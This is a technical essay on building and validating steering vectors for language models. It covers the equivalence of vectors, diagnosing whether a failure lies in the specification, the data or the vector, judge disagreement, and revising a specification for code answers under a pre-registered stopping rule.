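The vectors v and v + v₀ point in different directions but produce the same output. Adding any multiple of v₀ to v also leaves the output unchanged, so if one such direction exists, there are infinitely many equivalent vectors. For example, if the output depended only on the first two of three coordinates, steering with (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) would produce the same result.

Venkatesh and Kurapath built vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They then added random directions orthogonal to each vector and used classifiers to score the output on 100 new prompts. Over ten random directions, the scores for the original and altered vectors differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 they treat as negligible. They also compared each difference-in-means vector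 with the main direction of variation in the same activations. The two had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

The experiment is weaker evidence of equivalence than it appears, because its figures compare two steered outputs with each other and would also be small if neither vector had much effect. This is a particular concern for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54. If the first vector made the text clearly more positive, one would expect the second, which points partly the opposite way, to make it more negative. In a separate test with changed prompts, adding an orthogonal direction shifted truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations even on familiar prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this shift to noisy classifiers, but it is hard to reconcile with equivalence.

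Venkatesh and Kurapath's logit measurements show that the random directions did affect the model's outputs. Adding an orthogonal vector as long as v moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as adding v did. They stress that this shift was smaller than the distance between the outputs from v and from an unrelated random vector, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. But an unrelated vector of equal length is about √2 times as far from v as v + v⊥ is, so the ratio would be about 0.71 if every direction affected the logits equally. The Qwen ratios were all between 0.67 and 0.73.

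The paper estimates that 86% to 94% of the activation space has no effect on the output. It bases this estimate on how activations vary across 200 prompts rather than on J, but a direction in which activations rarely vary may still affect the output when someone pushes along it. If each prompt supplied one activation, 200 prompts could reveal at most 199 directions of variation among Llama's 4,096 dimensions. The reported percentages also don't match the paper's formula, which would give about 98% to 99% for Llama and 93% to 94% for Qwen.

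J changes with the prompt, so v₀ has to be invisible on every prompt of interest. The linear approximation also becomes less accurate as steering gets stronger. When Gao and colleagues used it to predict how steering would change preferences among answer letters, the correlation with the actual changes was 0.96 at a strength of 0.2 and 0.83 at 0.8. Two vectors that are equivalent under weak steering may therefore have different effects when steering is stronger.

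Successful steering still doesn't show that a vector is the only one with its effect, or that its name describes everything in it. The random directions mainly show that some incidental noise in a vector may have little effect on the trait being scored. But confounds such as brevity are not random, and they can matter a great deal when the test changes.

It matters to a builder whether two vectors are equivalent everywhere or only on the tests run so far. A vector for working examples and a vector for short snippets might produce the same answers to short library questions, but they would produce different answers to a request for a long program. Changing the test can therefore rule out particular explanations, though it can't narrow the possible vectors to one.

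A component of the steering vector that changes no relevant output does not affect whether the steered model meets the specification, but it can change how responses project onto the vector. Two code vectors could therefore steer identically but rank the held-out responses differently.

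## When should the specification be revised, and how?

When a steered model fails a test, the fault may lie in the specification, the contrast data or the vector. Rewriting the specification takes the least work, but it is also the easiest repair to misuse, because a builder who is free to reword the specification can make almost any vector satisfy it.

| Finding | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
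| Judges disagree about whether responses comply | The specification is unclear | Clarify the wording and label again |
| Judges agree, but many contrast pairs violate the specification | The data | Regenerate the pairs |
| Positives and negatives differ in a property outside the specification | A confound | Match the property in the pairs or remove it from the vector |
| The direction changes from one context to another (high granularity) | The scope is too wide, or it covers several behaviours | Narrow the scope or split the behaviour |
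| Held-out responses project as predicted, but steering fails | The layer, strength or method | Change one of them at a time |

It is best to start with the specification's wording, then move to the labels, the choice of pairs and finally the vector. Each depends on the one before it, so an unclear specification makes every later finding hard to interpret.

Rewording the specification won't help if judges agree that many pairs violate it. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering with personality traits, kept a response only if a judge gave it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. The coherence requirement would probably have removed many of the confused "apathetic" answers described earlier.

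A confound can also enter the vector when the specification is clearly worded. Hiramatsu and colleagues found components related to refusal in a vector built from unsafe answers, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Refusals don't belong in a specification for unsafe answers, so in this case the builder should correct the vector and leave the text alone. When the confound is brevity, it is less obvious whether to correct the vector or revise the specification, and the specification's author has to decide.

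The remedy for a changing direction is the least tested. Robertson and colleagues suggest using several vectors and choosing between them for each input, but they haven't tested it. Some of their narrowest concepts had the highest granularity, so narrowing the scope may not help. The earlier comparison between groups of questions shows whether splitting is worth trying.

When projections look right but steering fails, the source of the activations is worth checking, as well as the layer and strength. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), vectors from the last token of the prompt did not steer reliably on forced-choice personality questions, but a regression on averaged prompt activations worked well. Other sources may work better for other tasks, so the builder has to compare them on the task at hand.

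A fixed vector may sometimes not work at any setting. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes medical errors that were detectable in a model's activations but that steering did not correct. The vectors for different kinds of error were largely the same. Only 12% of their squared length lay outside their shared direction, compared with an average of 37% when the researchers shuffled the error categories. They calculated this over all layers together, so moving such a vector to another layer might not make it more specific to one kind of error.

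### Is the text or the vector at fault?

A builder can test the specification on its own by giving it to the unsteered model as an instruction. The same judges then score the prompted and steered responses to the same questions. Prompting doesn't depend on the contrast pairs, the layer or the steering strength, so a fault in any of those should affect only the steered responses.

| Prompted responses | Steered responses | Likely fault |
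|---|---|---|
| Comply | Fail | The vector, its data or its settings |
| Fail | Comply | The wording of the instruction |
| Fail | Fail | The text, or the model's ability |
| Judges disagree | Any result | The text is unclear |
| Comply, but the author dislikes them | Any result | The text leaves out something the author wants |

If both fail, the builder can add a few compliant answers to the prompt. If the model then succeeds, it is capable of the behaviour, so the problem is more likely to be the specification's text.

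Robertson and colleagues scored prompted and steered answers for their 20 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, again averaging the concept and coherence scores. For "evil", answers prompted with the five instructions averaged 85.6, while answers from the best steering setting averaged 79.8. The model could follow the instructions, so the shortfall came from steering.

For "apathetic", the instructions averaged 63.7, while steering reached 74.2. The best of the five instructions scored 76.4, so the low average was probably due largely to their wording. The concept's definition may also have contributed, because it calls for low effort while the coherence rubric gives full marks to answers that show a clear understanding of the question.

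The best steering setting beat the average instruction on ten of the 20 concepts. This comparison favours steering because it compares the best of many settings with an average.

Good responses to a prompt containing the specification don't prove that its wording is clear, because a capable model may fill gaps in a vague text with sensible guesses. Judges still have to apply the text to difficult cases.

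Prompting and steering also need separate tests. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, adding a description of an extroverted person to the prompt removed any visible effect of steering, whatever its strength. But Riedler and colleagues found that, for clarifying questions, an instruction and a vector together worked better than either alone. In both cases, a combined test alone would not have shown what the vector contributed.

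### What disagreement between judges reveals

The best evidence that disagreement can locate unclear wording comes from the much longer specifications that AI companies write for their models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. For example, one user asks for a paragraph that promises a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Twelve models answered each request, and a language model rated how far each answer favoured each value on a scale from 0 to 6. The spread of the ratings measured how much the models disagreed.

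Three of the twelve models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then checked answers from five OpenAI models, including o3 itself, against OpenAI's published specification. All five answers failed the check, or were unclear in their compliance, in 0.7% of the requests with low disagreement and 9.7% of those with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues argue that when very different answers all fail, the specification may not permit any answer. But difficult requests could also make models disagree and break clear rules, so the builder has to read the cases before concluding that the specification is at fault.

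The judges' own disagreements are closer to what a builder will see. Any two of the three judges agreed on about 72% of answers on average. Given how often they flagged answers, chance alone would produce about 52% agreement. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some of this disagreement reflects strictness rather than unclear wording. The two judges disagreed on 32.5% of answers. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% and o3 flagged 35.5%, so they had to disagree on at least 12.6%. Asking each judge to quote the clause behind its decision helps to separate general strictness from different readings of the text.

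Zhang and colleagues found three kinds of problem in the specification:

- **Contradiction.** One principle tells the model to assume good intentions, while safety rules restrict the same answer.
- **Ambiguity.** A parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because the omissions made it inaccurate. The text did not settle whether leaving something out counts as an inaccuracy.
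- **Missing detail.** All the models refused to explain how to build a firearm from household items, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. All the answers complied, although some were clearly more useful.

The study proposes using such cases to improve specifications but does not test whether the improved versions produce more agreement.

### First round: must the code run, and is brevity wanted?

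The author of the code specification begins with a statement of purpose: "A developer who asks how to do something should get code they can use immediately." This sentence stays fixed while the specification changes. (All numbers for the code example are again invented.)

Three judges apply the original wording, "answer code questions with working examples rather than explanations", to 200 held-out responses. They disagree on 52. Of these disagreements, 29 are about whether the code counts as working, 14 are about conceptual questions, and nine have no common cause.

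*Agile Deliberation* (2025) describes a way to use such disputes to refine a definition. The person who defines a visual concept rates the same images as other raters, and a language model suggests what the differences imply for the definition. The model is instructed not to generalise too far beyond that person's feedback. Revising a specification requires the same caution, because an author who accepts one configuration file has not necessarily accepted every file that contains no program.

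The author decides that code must run as written, because a developer can't immediately use a fragment with gaps. A configuration file counts if it solves the problem and the program it configures accepts it.

Brevity is not part of the behaviour. The author accepts a complete 80-line program and rejects a six-line answer to a user who asked for at least 500 words. Answers may still become shorter when code replaces prose, provided the user didn't request a particular length. The revised specification reads:

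"Answer code questions with code that runs as written and does what the user asked, rather than with explanations. Keep to any length the user requests; otherwise, length does not matter."

| Old wording | New wording | Contrast pairs to change | Check to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "working examples" | "code that runs as written and does what the user asked" | Replace positives whose code fails, and negatives that contain code meeting the new definition | Run the code, then have judges label fresh responses |
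| Nothing about length | "Keep to any length the user requests; otherwise, length does not matter" | Rebuild the pairs with matched length | Compare short and long held-out responses, then steer on requests for at least 500 words |

These are the checks most likely to show whether each change worked. Changing the pairs also produces a new vector, so the builder has to repeat the remaining checks before relying on it. If a change affects only how judges label held-out responses, the vector stays the same and the builder needs only new labels.

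### Second round: comments and conceptual questions

The judges apply the revised wording to 200 new responses and disagree on 34. Sixteen of the disputes are still about conceptual questions, which the first round did not address. Another 12 are about comments inside the code, which had rarely caused disputes before. The builder traces these to the rebuilt pairs, where the generating model had lengthened some examples by adding comments. One positive example has nine lines of code and 40 lines of comments explaining it.

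Developers use comments to see what to change, so the specification shouldn't ban them. The author counts comments as part of the code unless they take up more lines than the code itself. This limit is somewhat arbitrary, but a script can check it, and it excludes explanations disguised as comments. The response may also include up to two sentences outside the code on how to run or adapt it.

For conceptual questions, the statement of purpose gives a clear answer. Someone who asks why people dislike global variables isn't asking how to do something, so the specification should not apply. It now reads:

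"When a user asks how to do something in code, answer with code that runs as written and does what the user asked. Outside the code, write at most two sentences on how to run or adapt it, unless the user asks for more explanation. Comments count as explanation if they take up more lines than the code. Keep to any length the user requests; otherwise, length does not matter. Answer conceptual questions as the unsteered model would."

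| Old wording | New wording | Contrast pairs to change | Check to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rather than with explanations" | The limits on prose and comments | Replace positives that exceed either limit | Have judges label fresh responses, then count lines of comments in steered answers |
| "code questions" | "When a user asks how to do something in code", with conceptual questions excluded | Remove pairs built on conceptual questions | Steer on conceptual questions and compare with unsteered answers |

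Steering adds the same vector whatever the user asks, so it still affects answers to conceptual questions after the builder removes those questions from the pairs. The builder needs a classifier that switches steering on only for how-to questions, as Riedler and colleagues used one to detect ambiguity. A mistake by the classifier then counts as a failure of the steering method, not of the specification.

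Looking for counterexamples makes further gaps easier to find. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), one language model invents a case that the current definition of a concept would misclassify, another revises the definition, and the cycle repeats for 50 rounds. For the code specification, a model might suggest "Explain in 500 words how this sorting function works", which the exception for users who ask for more explanation already covers. The builder can search for counterexamples in the same way, but the specification's author should decide whether each one reveals a flaw, because a model that revises the text for every case could gradually move it away from its purpose.

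### Rewriting the target to fit the vector

The original code vector responds to both examples and brevity. Suppose the builder notices this and changes "working examples" in the specification to "short working examples". With the projections from the earlier two-by-two table, the probability that a compliant response outranks a non-compliant one rises from 0.91 to 0.96. The score improves only because the specification now matches the vector more closely. The vector is the same, and it still shortens answers when users ask for long ones.

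People also adjust written criteria to fit the outputs they see in work that doesn't involve steering vectors. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, nine experienced developers used a tool that suggested evaluation criteria and wrote automatic checks for them. The developers graded a language model's attempts to extract named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted new criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had.

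Some of these changes exposed ambiguity. One developer took "no hashtags" to mean the model should ignore #Nike, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both developers the same check, which matched only the second reading. Neither reading is wrong, and looking at outputs showed that the criterion needed more detail.

Other changes lowered the standard. Two developers required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then saw how often the model failed and wanted to require only that most of them were. They may have realised that their first rule was too strict for the task. But if they wanted to relax it only because the model kept breaking it, the new criterion would describe what the model did instead of what they needed.

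Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely. Their study can't establish this, since the sessions lasted 45 to 75 minutes and gave the developers little time to revise their criteria repeatedly. It also didn't measure whether the revised criteria were better than the originals.

Whether a text should be revised to match the activations depends on its purpose. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has a language model propose descriptions of a feature, test each on 12 texts that should activate it and 12 matched controls, and revise the descriptions that fail. This is the right procedure for explaining a feature, because the feature is fixed and the description has to match it. A builder can use this procedure to describe what the code vector encodes, but should keep that description separate from the specification.

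*Iterative Definition Refinement for Zero-Shot Classification via LLM-Based Semantic Prototype Optimization* (2026) comes closer to revising a specification from evidence about a model's representations. A language model rewrites definitions of webpage categories to separate them better in embedding space. After each revision, it receives a score for how well the new definitions classify webpages.

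The labels on those webpages don't change when the definitions do, so a definition that drifts from its category should lose accuracy. A builder who takes labels from the specification doesn't have this protection, because rewriting the specification also changes the labels.

It is still unknown whether revising a behaviour specification improves steering. Existing studies have found that people change their criteria as they read outputs, and that disagreement between judges can reveal unclear wording. But there seems to be no controlled test of the whole process, in which builders revise the specification using activation evidence and independent judges then check whether the steered model serves the original purpose better.

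### Safeguards and the stopping rule

The first protection against drift is a fixed statement of purpose. The author writes it before seeing any results and uses it to justify every later change to the specification. "Short working examples" can't be justified this way because short answers are not part of the purpose. If the author decides the purpose itself was wrong, the builder should start a new project with new data.

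The author should decide disputed cases without seeing their projections or knowing which responses came from the steered model. The builder should mix ordinary cases in with the disputed ones, as when relabelling the misses. If the author and the builder are the same person, they have to make the decisions before computing the projections.

It also helps to record the readings the author rejected. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision of an AI constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, and keeping the positions the document didn't adopt. The paper tests this process only in simulations. For the code specification, the author might mark "code must run" as settled and the limit on comments as contested. If someone later disputed the limit, the author could see that it was already contested and why the alternatives were rejected.

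After each change, the judges should relabel all the old responses, not just the disputed ones, because old labels can reflect a reading that the author has since abandoned. One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing that it was bad.

However, the old responses can't show whether the new wording is clear, because the author wrote it to settle those disagreements. Suppose the judges return to the 52 disputed responses after the first round and now disagree on only four. They disagreed on 34 of the 200 fresh responses, which is a much better estimate of how the text will work in practice. Each round therefore needs fresh questions and responses.

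The builder needs to write a stopping rule before the first revision. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Setting the limit in advance makes the claim that a vector meets its specification falsifiable, because a limit chosen after seeing the results may only describe them.

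The table applies such a rule to the code example. The steering results are percentage-point changes from unsteered answers. The first column of these results comes from the earlier tests, and each later round uses 400 new questions of each kind.

| Measure | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed responses out of 200 | 52 | 34 | 11 | Below 10% |
| Brevity effect as a share of the example effect | 75% | 15% | 14% | Below 25% |
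| Working examples for how-to questions | +41 | +36 | +35 | At least +20 |
| Answers of 500 words when requested | −49 | −5 | −4 | No worse than −10 |
| Working examples for conceptual questions | +42 | +39 | +3 | No more than +10 |

The rule requires the whole 95% interval to lie within the limit for both the disputed responses and the steering results. Eleven disputes out of 200 give an interval of about 3.1% to 9.6%, which just passes, but 12 would fail. The 4-point fall in long answers also passes, with an interval of about ±4.5 points. With only 100 questions, the interval would be about ±9 points, and the same result would fail.

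The first round clarified what counts as working code and greatly reduced the brevity effect, but the vector still added code to conceptual answers. The second version meets every limit, so the builder stops, even if a third might score slightly better.

Each new round of testing also gives a poor specification another chance to pass by luck. If the chance were 5% per round, the chance of passing at least once in three independent rounds would be about 14%. The builder should therefore keep an extra set of questions and responses unopened until a version passes, then use it once to confirm the result.

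The rule should also limit the number of rounds, perhaps to three. If the third version still fails but prompted responses comply, the builder can use the prompt instead of the vector. If judges still disagree about the prompted responses, the author probably hasn't decided what the model should do.
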